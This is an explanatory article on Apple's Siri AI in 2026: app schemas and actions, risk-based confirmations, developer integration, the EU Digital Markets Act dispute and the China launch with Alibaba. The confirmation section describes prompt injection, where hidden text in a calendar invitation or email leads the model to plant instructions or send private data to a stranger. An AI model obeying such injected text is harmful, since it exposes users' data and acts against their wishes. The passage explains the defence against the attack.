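The model then chooses the action for sending a message. Apple says that an action with a schema becomes a tool for the Siri model, which compares the request with the tools' definitions and picks one. Apple's talks don't explain how Siri AI links several actions into one task, and a developer asked about this in the forum thread *App Intents*. The usual method is an agent loop, and nothing Apple has published suggests that Siri AI works differently.

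Siri AI then works out the details of the message. If the user knows two people called Sam, it can show both and ask which one to text. It can also learn from the user's habits. It already has a record of messages sent through Siri, but it can't learn from a message the user types by hand unless the app reports it. Apple calls such a report a donation and keeps it in a temporary record. If the user regularly writes to Sam in one app, Siri AI may then choose that app without asking. Developers have a reason to exaggerate how much people use their apps, and Apple warns that the system may ignore an app that donates excessively.

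After any confirmation, the messaging app's own code sends the text. The app then returns the sent message to the system as an entity, so Siri AI can refer to it later. If the user notices a mistake, saying "Unsend that" should be enough to retract the message.

### When the request refers to the screen

If the email is already open, the user might say, "Text this to Sam," and Siri AI has to work out what "this" means. It can read text on the screen, but without help from the app it gets only what is visible. In Apple's example of a track list in a music app, Siri AI can read the titles but can't play a track, and it may not be able to answer a question about the artist if the artist's name isn't showing.

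Developers can fix this by attaching entities to what the app displays. "Play the third one" then refers to a particular song that the app can find and play. In long lists, Siri AI can also identify items that the user selected and then scrolled out of view.

Siri AI must also move content from one app to another. The first app exports the item in a form that other apps can accept, and the second either matches it to something it already has or creates a new item. For instance, a contact from a messaging app can become the person to call in a phone app. The first app controls what it exports, so the second can't use this method to take everything the first contains.

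A developer who tested onscreen awareness reported that Siri AI seemed to read the screen directly and ignore the data he had attached. In his forum thread, *Siri AI’s onscreen awareness can’t understand an AppEntity without a schema?*, he suspected that this was because his data didn't use one of Apple's schemas. One test is weak evidence, but it fits Apple engineers' statement in June that Siri AI relies on schemas to reason about an app's content and actions.

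### When the user has to confirm

Before Siri AI carries out an action, another part of the system estimates the risk. According to Apple's June conference talk *Secure your app* (2026), the estimate combines a fixed rating for the type of action, taken from the action's schema, with the current state of the system. If the overall risk is high, the action runs only if the user confirms it.

Deleting photos, sending data off the device and changing something shared with other people can all count as high risk. Siri AI might change a private calendar event without asking but ask before changing a lunch with other guests. It treats items as private by default, so developers have to mark shared items as shared, or Siri AI may fail to ask for confirmation when it should.

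Apple uses timers as one example of how a seemingly harmless action can be risky. A timer can have a label, which the model writes. Text hidden in a calendar invitation could cause the model to put an instruction in that label. When the user later asks which timers are running, the model reads the label and may follow the instruction. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system treats text it is reading as a command. Apple says that because of this risk, the system can't always skip confirmation for timers, and it considers the current situation as well as the type of action.

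An email can carry the same attack. An attacker could hide instructions in the itinerary for the model to send the user's private information to a stranger instead of sending the arrival time to Sam. A confirmation that shows the recipient and the message gives the user a chance to notice, but it offers less protection to someone who habitually approves such prompts without reading them. Apple describes the problem as an active area of research and advises developers to reduce the risk, since they can't yet eliminate it.

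Apple's rules suggest that Siri AI would ask for confirmation before texting Sam, because the message would contain private information and the model would have just read an email from someone else. But in Apple's demonstration with a sample messaging app, Siri AI sends a message without opening the app, and the presenter doesn't mention a confirmation. The user had dictated that message, which may have lowered the risk. Apple has not published the ratings or the level at which Siri AI has to ask.

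Siri works from the lock screen, so anyone holding the phone could try to use it to read or delete something. As a separate safeguard, each schema has a default rule on whether the user must unlock the device first. Developers can make that rule stricter but not weaker. They can also configure confirmations for certain situations, according to an answer in the forum thread *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

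### What developers have to do

How much work a developer has to do, and what they get for it, depends on the type of app. Apple's *App schema domains* lists twelve categories that work with Siri AI: audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos and reminders. A more general set lets any app offer two actions, searching its content and opening an item.

Apple also has schemas for web browsers, spreadsheets, word processors, e-book readers and several other kinds of app, but those work only in Shortcuts, its app for building automations. There was no finance category in June, as a developer pointed out to Apple's engineers.

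An online marketplace can use the general search action. If a user asks Siri AI to order a bicycle there, the app opens at its search results and the user completes the purchase by hand. Developers can also offer up to ten actions as App Shortcuts, according to an Apple engineer in the forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*. These are less flexible because the developer has to write the phrases that start them, and the user has to include the app's name.

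Many developers found this confusing. In the thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, someone replying to zulfishah asked whether Siri AI worked with custom actions at all and called the documentation "ambiguous and at times contradictory". Apple's engineers got the same question repeatedly in June. They answered that full integration requires a schema, and that apps that no schema fits could use App Shortcuts and search instead.

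Another developer asked why Apple hadn't let apps describe their abilities in ordinary text, as some tools for GPT and Claude do. The engineers replied that fixed schemas make it easier to support more languages, let people use the same phrases in every messaging app, and let Apple build in security checks. These are good reasons for an assistant that can delete photos or send money. But an unusual app can offer Siri AI very little until Apple writes a suitable category for it.

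On 3 November 2026, Apple partly changed course by letting developers begin connecting their apps to Siri AI in a test version of iOS 27.3 (Hardy, 2026, *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*). The preview adds custom actions and multi-step "skills" (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*). It also works in French (Quintet, 2026, *Apple Just Opened Siri AI to Every App, Here's What Changes*).

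Developers can test these integrations internally, but Apple won't accept App Store submissions that use them until spring 2027. The preview is also restricted in the EU and has daily usage limits, and there will be charges for heavier use in the future, according to Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026). TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026) mentions a cap of about 40 actions per app, although this figure comes from an AI-generated podcast summary.

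In the system Apple described in June, an action's schema supplied the risk rating that Siri AI used to decide when to ask the user. A custom action, which a developer has invented, needs a rating from somewhere else, or Siri AI won't be able to decide reliably when to ask.

### Which apps took part

In July, Lovejoy (2026) reported in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* that Siri AI had begun getting information from outside apps in the third test version of iOS 27. According to Cult of Mac, it seemed to work at that point with only a couple of electric-car apps, which could give Siri AI the car's battery level.

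In early September, about a week before release, the New York Times found that Gmail and WhatsApp did not yet work with Siri AI. When asked to order paper towels from Amazon, Siri AI opened the Amazon app and searched for them but did not place an order. Actions that developers had set up for the old Siri, such as calling an Uber or a Lyft, still worked. Google and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, declined to comment on their plans, and Amazon did not immediately respond. The Times article is the most detailed check of the large apps. It is unclear whether any of the three companies had added fuller support by December.

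All three have a reason to hold back because they offer their own assistants. If people ask Siri AI to find their email or do their shopping, they have less reason to open Gemini or Amazon's Alexa+. Smaller developers that charge for AI features in their apps could lose that income if Siri AI provides the same features for free. Eric Seufert, an advertising analyst, told the Times that developers would also worry about losing their direct relationship with customers. Apple offers developers little in return beyond the prospect of a more useful app.

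Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, argued that when support is partial, people who can't tell which requests will work stop making them. Some apps have workarounds. Gmail users can add their account to Apple's Mail app, where Siri AI should be able to search it, but WhatsApp users can't bring their messages into Apple's Messages app in the same way.

### Gemini on Android and the ChatGPT app

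When Apple announced Siri AI, Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) argued that rivals had already moved on to agents that could write code, search complicated sets of files and handle office work. Siri AI can also take several steps on its own, but most of Apple's examples are short tasks on the user's devices.

Gemini is the closest equivalent, because Google controls Android as Apple controls iOS. It can already find emails in the Gmail app, which Siri AI can't do. According to ArcTouch (2026), an app developer, Google's AppFunctions system lets Android developers describe what their apps do in ordinary language. That is more flexible than Apple's fixed schemas, and closer to what Apple began testing in November. But Android developers, like iOS developers, have to add this support before Gemini can use their apps this way.

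The ChatGPT app can search an online account that the user has linked to it, such as Gmail, so it could find the flight time. On an iPhone, however, it can't look through Apple's Messages app, use the index that Siri AI searches, or directly start another app's actions. When a developer asked in June whether an app could coordinate other apps in this way, Apple's engineers pointed to Apple's own system orchestrator. ChatGPT could write the message to Sam, but the user would have to send it. Apple and the European Commission are in dispute over whether Apple must give rival assistants the same access as Siri AI.

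## The dispute with the European Commission over iPhones and iPads

Owners of iPhones and iPads in the European Union who installed Apple's 2026 software kept the old Siri. Apple had warned them of this on 8 June, the day it announced Siri AI, and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that sets duties for the largest digital platforms so that rivals can compete on them. The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, replied the next day that nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching. By December relations between the two sides had improved, but Apple still had not given a launch date.

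### Which devices are affected

According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), EU users can use Siri AI on the Mac and Vision Pro, but none of its features are available to them on the iPhone or iPad. They also can't use it on the Apple Watch, where it requires a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. The exclusion covers the 27 member states, so it does not apply in Britain, Switzerland or Norway.

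Some news outlets, including Notebookcheck, wrongly listed the Apple Watch among the devices that would have Siri AI in the EU. The mistake probably came from Apple's main announcement that day, which had also included the watch. By the next morning, Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) listed iPhones, watches and iPads as the excluded devices.

The split between devices arises because the Commission applies the DMA to a company, or "gatekeeper", only for services it has named in advance. For Apple these are iOS, iPadOS, the Safari browser and the App Store, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. The Mac and Vision Pro operating systems are not on the list, so Apple can put Siri AI on a Mac without having to open the Mac to rival assistants. The watch's system isn't on the list either, but Apple says the watch lacks Siri AI only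 because it depends on the phone.

Apple does not let developers in the EU test or use Siri AI features on iOS, iPadOS or watchOS, even if most of their customers live elsewhere. In August 2026 an EU developer asked on Apple's forum, in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, how to check on a real phone that Siri AI could find an app's actions, fill in the details and handle errors. A Mac might help with part of that, but developers can't use it to see how the app behaves on an iPhone.

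### The interoperability duty

The dispute is over Article 6(7) of the DMA. It obliges a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own products use, but not to the rest of the system.

If Apple offered Siri AI on iPhones in the EU, OpenAI could ask Apple to give ChatGPT the same index search and app actions, which ChatGPT now lacks, and Apple could not charge for them. Withholding Siri AI there is a lawful way to comply because it leaves Apple with no new abilities to share.

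Article 6(7) also allows a gatekeeper to take measures to stop outside access from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features. The measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper must justify them. Apple could therefore restrict a rival assistant's access to the iPhone, but it would have to show that a weaker restriction would not be enough. The clause doesn't provide for a period in which rivals get no access. It also refers to integrity but not to privacy, which the EU protects mainly through its data-protection law.

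The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DMA, or 20 percent for a repeat offence. It can add periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. Based on Apple's sales of about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, the maximum fine would be roughly $42 billion, or $83 billion for a repeat offence, and the maximum periodic penalty would be roughly $57 million a day. If a company breaks the rules systematically, the Commission can, as a last resort, make it sell part of its business. Actual fines under the DMA have been much smaller. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million over its App Store rules.

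### Apple's case

Apple objects mainly to how much access rivals would get. In its statement, Apple says regulators have adopted an "extreme interpretation" of the DMA that would require it to let any virtual assistant read users' private data and control other apps from the day Siri AI launched in the EU. According to Apple, the assistant could read and send messages, buy things, open files and take actions in any app, without the user's "ongoing visibility and control".

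Apple then argues that this would be dangerous because attackers can hijack AI systems. It cites security researchers who have shown that a hijacked system can steal passwords and photos, or permanently alter files and account settings, without the user's consent.

Siri AI is exposed to some of the same attacks, so the risk of hijacking alone can't justify treating rivals differently. Apple's better argument is that it built protections around the model, namely confirmations before risky actions and Private Cloud Compute, and a rival assistant might have neither.

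A reader commenting under MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026) explained the worry more concretely than Apple did. Siri AI's index of the user's data stays on the phone, but another company's assistant with the same access could copy an enormous amount of it to that company's servers. A user who carelessly approved one permission request could then cause an irreversible breach. The reader thought Apple would need to approve which companies could ask for access, and then give users a clear choice about how much to share.

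Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which rival assistants would reach the same features as Siri AI. Apple has published very little about how it would work. Presumably a rival would send its request to the intermediary, which would carry it out or refuse. If ChatGPT needed a flight's arrival time, for instance, it might get one line of an email without seeing the rest of the mailbox. That would fit Bloomberg's report that Apple wanted to limit the data assistants could reach.

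Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and then introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. With a launch in September 2026, the introduction would have finished around March 2028. The Commission refused and, according to Apple, accepted none of the company's other proposals. Federighi said regulators' "refusal to engage constructively" left Apple without a timeline.

Apple used part of its conference keynote to explain the exclusion, according to a Verge article by Robert Hart, copied in techyes' *Apple europe dma siri ai* (2026). Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, told The Verge that the company did not currently have "a solution that we can engineer for".

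### The Commission's case

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied at a press briefing in Brussels on 9 June. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes him as saying that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because the DMA does not prohibit new products. He said Apple had not looked for a compliant solution and had instead asked for an 18-month exemption. During that time, he said, other assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

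Regnier added that the Commission would not grant exemptions, just as a police officer would not excuse a driver from the speed limit. This slightly overstates the law, because the DMA allows the Commission to suspend a duty that threatens a company's economic viability in the EU due to exceptional circumstances beyond the company's control, and to exempt a company on grounds of public health or public security. Apple would struggle to show that Siri AI qualifies on either basis, and it has not said that it tried.

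The European Commission later responded on its questions-and-answers page that Apple has to give others access to features equivalent to those its own products use, "subject to user consent". It said Apple had been in contact but had offered no concrete proposal that would comply with the law, and had only asked for an exemption of "18+ months", which the Commission considers unlawful. The Commission also worries that a head start would entrench Apple in a market that is still forming. The DMA is meant to prevent such entrenchment in advance instead of punishing it years later.

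It is reasonable to fear that an assistant like Siri AI could become entrenched. An assistant that can act on the user's messages and habits becomes more useful as people rely on it, and developers spend their time on whichever assistant has the best access to apps. If Siri AI were the only assistant with that access for 18 months, a rival would have to persuade people to give up something that already worked.

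MacRumors reports that a Commission official told the Financial Times that rivals would have had to wait "at least two years if not more". The official presumably meant that companies would need time to build on the access after Apple granted it. But ChatGPT and Gemini were well established before Siri AI existed, so Apple would still have had competitors.

Cardoso, speaking for the Commission in The Verge's article, also objected that it was not for Apple to decide which AI tools EU citizens use. A critic quoted in the same article compared Apple's privacy and security model to a Jenga tower, because it depends on Apple controlling every layer and might collapse once other companies connect to it. Apple could accept much of that description, but it would conclude that regulators should be careful about which of its controls they remove.

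### How far the two accounts conflict

Apple and the Commission agree on more than their tone suggests. Both say the Commission rejected a plan under which Apple would launch first and give rivals full access later. Apple doesn't really dispute Regnier's point that the DMA allows new products. It objects to what the law would require on launch day, which it decided was too dangerous or too costly.

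Apple describes that condition as nearly unlimited access for any AI system, while the Commission describes it as access equivalent to Siri AI's, with the user's consent. Even equivalent access would be very broad, because Siri AI's own access is. But Apple's description leaves out that a user would first have to choose and authorise the rival assistant.

The Commission's term "user consent" is also vague. It could mean one permission when someone installs the assistant, after which it acts freely, or a question before each risky action, as with Siri AI. Many of the dangers Apple lists are less alarming if it is allowed to require the same confirmations from rivals as from Siri AI. Otherwise its objection is strong, because a hijacked assistant can do damage in seconds. Neither side has explained publicly which meaning the Commission intended.

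The accounts also conflict over whether the Trusted System Agent was a real proposal. Apple says it "designed a solution". The Commission official told the Financial Times that contact about the idea had been limited, and that Apple had supplied no details beyond the general concept and had "focused on obtaining a green light to delay compliance". Both accounts could be true if Apple had a design on paper and wanted the Commission to approve the schedule before it built anything, though the Commission would then have had little to evaluate.

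Some evidence supports this view. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* cites a report by the journalist Lellouche that Apple said none of its engineers were working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors. Joswiak's remark that Apple had no solution to engineer for is consistent with this. Michael Tsai's blog (2026) calls Apple's wording unclear, "perhaps intentionally so", and suggests that Apple wanted to appear to have done a lot of extra work to comply. None of this shows that Apple was bluffing, because a company has little reason to spend months on a system that a regulator has already refused to accept on the proposed terms.

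The 18-month period is also hard to judge because Apple has not published the schedule for it. Apple says it would have introduced the intermediary gradually, so some access might have arrived early, which would make "exemption" an unfair description of the plan. But if the most useful abilities, such as searching personal data, had come last, rivals would have been nearly as badly off as under a full exemption.

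On 9 June, Michael Biehler, an EU citizen, asked the Commission for documents that could settle parts of the dispute: its correspondence with Apple about Siri AI since September 2025, the minutes of their meetings and any internal assessment of the Trusted System Agent. The exchange is public in *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent"* (Biehler, 2026). Officials extended their deadline from 30 June to 22 July because several departments held relevant documents, and then refused the request, although Biehler had said he would accept redacted versions.

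The refusal means outsiders can't check how detailed Apple's proposal was, what access the Commission demanded, or which side stopped engaging. Apple could show how detailed its proposal was by publishing the design. It hasn't, which is slight evidence for the Commission's account, although companies often keep unfinished security designs private.

### Critics of Apple and of the Commission

Some of Apple's critics thought the announcement was a tactic. In *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, a German article published the morning after Apple's statement, Nicolas (2026) found the way Apple communicated the delay more remarkable than the delay itself. He called the press release unusually sharp and read it as an early attempt to control the story and shift responsibility to the EU. EU officials did face public pressure, receiving hundreds of emails from consumers who accused them of denying Europeans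 the new technology, according to a Financial Times report summarised by MacRumors.

MobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) goes further and calls the DMA a pretext. It argues that Siri AI was probably unfinished, that many languages were missing, and that Apple could have launched in the EU without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini. But Apple released the same unfinished beta to EU users on the Mac, so the state of the software can't be why it withheld the iPhone version. Because English is not the first language of most people in the EU, the missing languages did mean that Apple gave up less by withholding it than it would have a year or two later.

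A more serious suggestion is that Apple could have released Siri AI in the EU without personal context and app actions. Answering questions from the web or drafting text requires little that an ordinary app can't already do, so this reduced version would have raised fewer problems under Article 6(7). Apple would have had to maintain a separate European version and may reasonably have preferred to wait, but its statement doesn't mention the option.

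The Mac also complicates Apple's argument. Pixel Envy notes that macOS is relatively unrestricted and that many third-party assistants may already run on it, with obvious risks to privacy and security. A Mac user can let an app read files and control other programs. Apple allows this and still sells the Mac as a secure computer, so it can't believe that giving other companies' software wide access is always unacceptable.

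Apple can answer that far more people own iPhones than Macs, and that a phone holds its owner's messages, location and payment cards and goes everywhere with them. Apple has also designed the iPhone from the start to keep apps away from each other's data, and users may expect that to continue. These points support a stricter permission system on the phone than on the Mac, but they are weaker support for keeping rivals out altogether while allowing Siri AI in.

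On 17 August, John Gruber published a very critical post on his Apple blog, Daring Fireball. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026), written for the French site MacGeneration, credits the post with reviving the debate over who was blocking Siri AI. Lefebvre compared Apple's account with the Commission's page and found them rather different, but accepted that Apple's reasoning starts from a real obligation.

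Some MacRumors readers defended Apple, complaining that the EU had changed the rules after Apple built its system. One wrote that Apple would never let everything on a phone flow to Grok, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Others replied that Apple could ship Siri as the default and let customers install a different assistant.

### The parallel case against Google

The Commission was already working out what Article 6(7) means for AI assistants on Google's Android. In January 2026 it opened specification proceedings, a formal process for telling a gatekeeper in detail how to comply. It wanted outside AI services to have equally effective access to the Android features that Google's own services, such as Gemini, use. It gave itself three months to send Google draft measures and six months to finish.

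Google received the draft in April. Under it, a competing assistant should be able to carry out tasks in the apps on an Android device, such as sending an email from the user's preferred email app, ordering food or sharing a photo with friends. These tasks are very close to the app actions that Apple advertises for Siri AI. So about two months before it announced Siri AI, Apple had a fairly clear indication of what the Commission would expect on the iPhone.

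A second set of proceedings, opened at the same time, concerned Google's search data and whether AI chatbots qualify to receive some of it. The dispute with Apple has no directly comparable issue.

A final decision on Android was due by the end of July. The European Commission's page, which also covers the June dispute over Siri AI, describes the measures only as proposals. The final details matter to Apple, which could ask for the same terms if the Commission lets Google check outside assistants or require confirmation for risky actions.

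The Commission official who spoke to the Financial Times contrasted Apple with Google, saying that changes to Android had led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how Google could comply and avoid large fines. The comparison is partly fair, because Google worked with the Commission on specific features, while Apple, by the Commission's account, presented a concept and asked for time.

But Google kept offering Gemini on Android phones in the EU while the Commission was still deciding how it should open Android to competitors. Rivals therefore waited for some of their access while Google's assistant was on the market, which Regnier said the Commission could not allow for Siri AI. The legal difference is that Google never received permission to delay and accepted the risk of a non-compliance case, while Apple asked for a promise in advance. A specification decision carries no fine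 and does not determine whether a gatekeeper has complied, so the Commission can still open a separate case for non-compliance.

Apple went through the same process after the Commission opened two specification proceedings on iOS and iPadOS in September 2024. One led to detailed measures on nine features that connected devices use, so that other companies' watches and headphones would work better with an iPhone. The other set out how Apple must handle developers' requests for access, with better documentation and predictable deadlines. The Commission says it consulted security experts in both cases. It could open a third proceeding, on AI assistants, in which it would give Apple a detailed list of requirements and publish an explanation of how it weighs the security risks. Neither side has announced one.

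### The first delay, in 2024 and 2025

Apple had withheld AI features from EU iPhones before. In June 2024 it warned that the DMA might keep Apple Intelligence out of the EU that year. The first features reached American users on 28 October 2024, and Apple said the same day that EU iPhones and iPads would start to get them in April 2025, according to iphonewalle's *Apple Intelligence Rolling Out in the European Union Starting in April 2025* (2024), a copy of a MacRumors article. EU Mac users could already use Apple Intelligence in US English. The features arrived on EU iPhones and iPads in spring 2025 with iOS 18.4.

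Some observers expect the same again, mainly because of that history. Both times, the release came to the Mac first, and it came in English months before most European languages. One MacRumors reader predicted that Siri AI would reach EU iPhones as soon as German, Italian and Spanish were ready.

Two differences weaken the comparison. In October 2024, Apple named a month for the EU launch, but this time it gave none, as Stan (2026) points out in the headline of *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The earlier tools for rewriting text and making custom emoji also didn't depend on searching a user's data across apps or acting inside them, so Apple had much less to open to competitors.

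iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a Mac, is a less encouraging precedent. Apple said in the same June 2024 announcement that it would withhold the feature from the EU, and still listed it as delayed there in September 2025.

### From the June call to December 2026

Tim Cook, then Apple's outgoing chief executive, held a video call on 30 June with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the call the next day, described it as a "constructive exchange" and said work was continuing, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, noted that neither side said what they had agreed, and suspected it was very little. Even so, the polite statement was a change from three weeks earlier, when each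 side had accused the other of not engaging.

On 18 August Apple (2026) announced changes for apps in the European Union, a separate matter that had also caused friction with the Commission. Siri AI launched on 14 September with the EU exclusion in place.

Apple softened its wording in the autumn. On 13 October it presented new home products, including the HomeView, a speaker-equipped tablet that it does not sell in the EU. *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026) reported that the small print on Apple's German site contained a new sentence saying that Apple was working "constructively" with the EU to find a way forward. In June, Federighi had used almost the same word to describe what he said regulators refused to do.

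Malte Kirchner, a German journalist, then heard on the sidelines of an Apple event in late October that the outlook was better than the footnote suggested. He said so on his podcast, Apfelfunk. mobiFlip repeated it on 2 November and added that an agreement over alternative app stores probably cleared the way. The information is second-hand, from an unnamed source, and neither Apple nor the Commission has publicly confirmed it.

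The same article predicts that Siri AI will reach EU iPhones in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5, in German as well as English. That date is the author's guess, based on the earlier delay and his expectation that Apple will finish the beta around then.

On 26 October, Apple added more languages to Siri AI but did not make it available on iPhones in the EU. By early December 2026, Apple had not announced a date for launching Siri AI on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch in the EU, and neither Apple nor the Commission had published terms for giving rival assistants access.

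## Why Siri AI is not offered in China

In its press release *WWDC26* (2026), Apple excluded China from the launch of Siri AI and the rest of that year's Apple Intelligence additions, and gave unfinished regulatory work as the reason. 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri AI launches in English this month* reports that Apple repeated the exclusion at its September event. Apple didn't specify the requirements.

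Apple published a separate statement about the EU on the same day in June. MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) quotes several paragraphs of it and covers China in one line. Yet the Chinese exclusion is wider than the EU one, because it also applies to the Mac, the Vision Pro and the other AI features Apple announced in June.

Apple has not explained the difference in tone. In Europe it could hope that annoyed customers would put pressure on the regulator, but that was unlikely to work in China. Apple also had a lot to lose from a public quarrel in China, because it sells tens of millions of phones there and its suppliers still assemble most iPhones in the country.

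### Which phones and users the exclusion covers

Apple's 2026 press release says only "China". A more exact rule appears in an Apple support document on Apple Intelligence, which 9to5Mac quoted in spring 2025. Siri AI is part of Apple Intelligence, so the same rule should apply to it. The rule depends first on where the owner bought the device:

| Device bought in | User is in | Apple Account region | Apple Intelligence |
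|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Anywhere | Any | Blocked |
| Elsewhere | Mainland China | Mainland China | Blocked |
| Elsewhere | Mainland China | Elsewhere | Works |
| Elsewhere | Outside mainland China | Any | Works, unless another regional limit applies |

An American who takes a phone from home to Shanghai therefore keeps Siri AI. A Shanghai resident who imports a phone from Japan can use Siri AI at home only with an account registered in another country, and so gives up the Chinese App Store. Someone who buys a phone in Shanghai and moves to Canada can't use Siri AI at all. One 9to5Mac reader bought an iPhone while visiting China and still had no AI features after leaving. heise's *Apple devices from China* points out that Apple's earlier block in the EU was much looser, because people could soon get round it by creating an American App Store account.

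Apple's term "China mainland" excludes Hong Kong, so the rule does not block a phone bought there. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Apple Intelligence & Siri menu missing on Hong Kong iPhone 16e*, one owner reported that the AI settings were missing in the first test version of iOS 27. The owner suspected a bug, and a single report about early test software is poor evidence of a policy.

### The Chinese rules for generative AI

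China's main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those from foreign companies. If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

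The company applies through the regulator's local office. It submits its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and officials then test the model. Technical guidance from February 2024 shows roughly what they look for. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and when its staff check the answers to 1,000 of them, at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a second list. It must refuse no more than 5 percent of those on a third, which stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

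The duties continue after launch. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. If it discovers someone using the service for illegal activity, it must act against that user, keep records and tell the authorities.

This last duty fits badly with the privacy design of Private Cloud Compute, under which Apple could discover almost no misuse. The duty applies only to misuse that the provider discovers, so Apple might not break the rule as written, but it would have to persuade officials to accept such a system.

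Data law is another difficulty, because a company needs a government security assessment before it sends large numbers of people's personal information out of China. Some Siri AI requests send personal data to a server, so Apple would probably need servers inside the country. Apple has done something similar with iCloud, its storage service, which a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government has operated for mainland users since 2018.

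### Why Google's part makes registration harder

In practice, foreign companies have needed Chinese partners, although the Interim Measures don't mention Google or ban foreign models outright. A senior official at the internet regulator told the Financial Times in November 2024 that a foreign company without a Chinese partner would face a long and difficult process. Samsung was already using Baidu's models for AI features on the phones it sells in China.

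The February 2024 guidance, since replaced by a national standard, also told providers who build on another company's foundation model to use one the authorities had already registered. Google does not offer Gemini in China. A product that only calls a registered Chinese model can go through a lighter procedure.

Apple could argue that its models are its own and only learned from Gemini's answers. That may be true of four of the five models, but regulators can require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Apple would then have to account for data that Gemini produced, and Google keeps most details of Gemini secret. The fifth model, Cloud Pro, depends on Google's data centres, and Google has none in mainland China. Apple would have to host the model elsewhere, replace it or offer Siri AI without it.

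The content tests are probably a smaller obstacle. A model trained on Gemini's answers would presumably describe the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 if asked, and a Chinese service must avoid that subject. But Apple can put a filter between the model and the user, and it seems to have prepared one for its older AI features. Neither Apple nor the regulator has said which of these problems is delaying Siri AI.

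### The search for a Chinese partner

Apple's first candidate was apparently Baidu, the search company. A deal reportedly faltered in December 2024 over technical problems and disagreements about privacy (AppleInsider, 2026). The Information reported that Baidu wanted to store and analyse iPhone users' queries, which Apple would not allow.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models, was the first to confirm a partnership with Apple. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said at a conference in Dubai in February 2025 that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba. According to press reports that month, Alibaba was building the main system and Baidu had a smaller role. Bloomberg described Alibaba's contribution as a software layer that sat on top of Apple's own on-device models and could censor their output.

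The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the White House and a House of Representatives committee on China had asked Apple what data it would share under the deal and what it had promised Chinese regulators. They worried that the deal would help Alibaba improve its AI. In June the Financial Times reported that the Chinese regulator was delaying the application because of President Trump's trade war. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. American objections may have slowed the deal, but they did not stop it.

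PhoneArena reported that Mark Gurman of Bloomberg had heard Apple Intelligence features would arrive in China with iOS 26.2 and 26.3, but they didn't. On 30 March 2026, Apple Intelligence appeared on some Chinese users' iPhones and disappeared within hours. Gurman reported that Apple had no approval to release it. The accidental release suggests that Apple had working software by then and was mainly waiting for permission.

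The regulator registered Apple's service in July 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). Alibaba told Reuters that Qwen would provide text and image generation across Apple's iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro software. An unnamed source said Baidu would also supply models. In October the industry ministry, which licenses phones, gave Apple permits to add Qwen and Alibaba's image model, Tongyi Wanxiang, to its iPhones, according to a South China Morning Post report quoted in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

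Apple announced the partnership with Alibaba on 31 October, Beijing time, and promised a public release in December, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *苹果国行Apple智能开放测试，计划12月随iOS 27.3正式版推出* (2026). Developers in China received a test version on 4 November. Apple issued a third test version on 1 December, with the public release still due that month, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

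### What Chinese iPhone users are getting instead

The December release mostly contains features Apple began offering elsewhere in 2024 and 2025, such as writing tools, summaries, live translation and photo editing. It leaves out Siri AI and everything else Apple announced at the June 2026 conference (TechNode, *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration*, 2026).

Qwen takes the place that ChatGPT has in other countries. The old Siri can pass requests to Qwen, and users can ask Qwen about a photo, a PDF or a presentation, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). Users can also type to Siri, which Apple says has become better at following a conversation. Siri still cannot search a user's messages for a flight time and then text it to someone.

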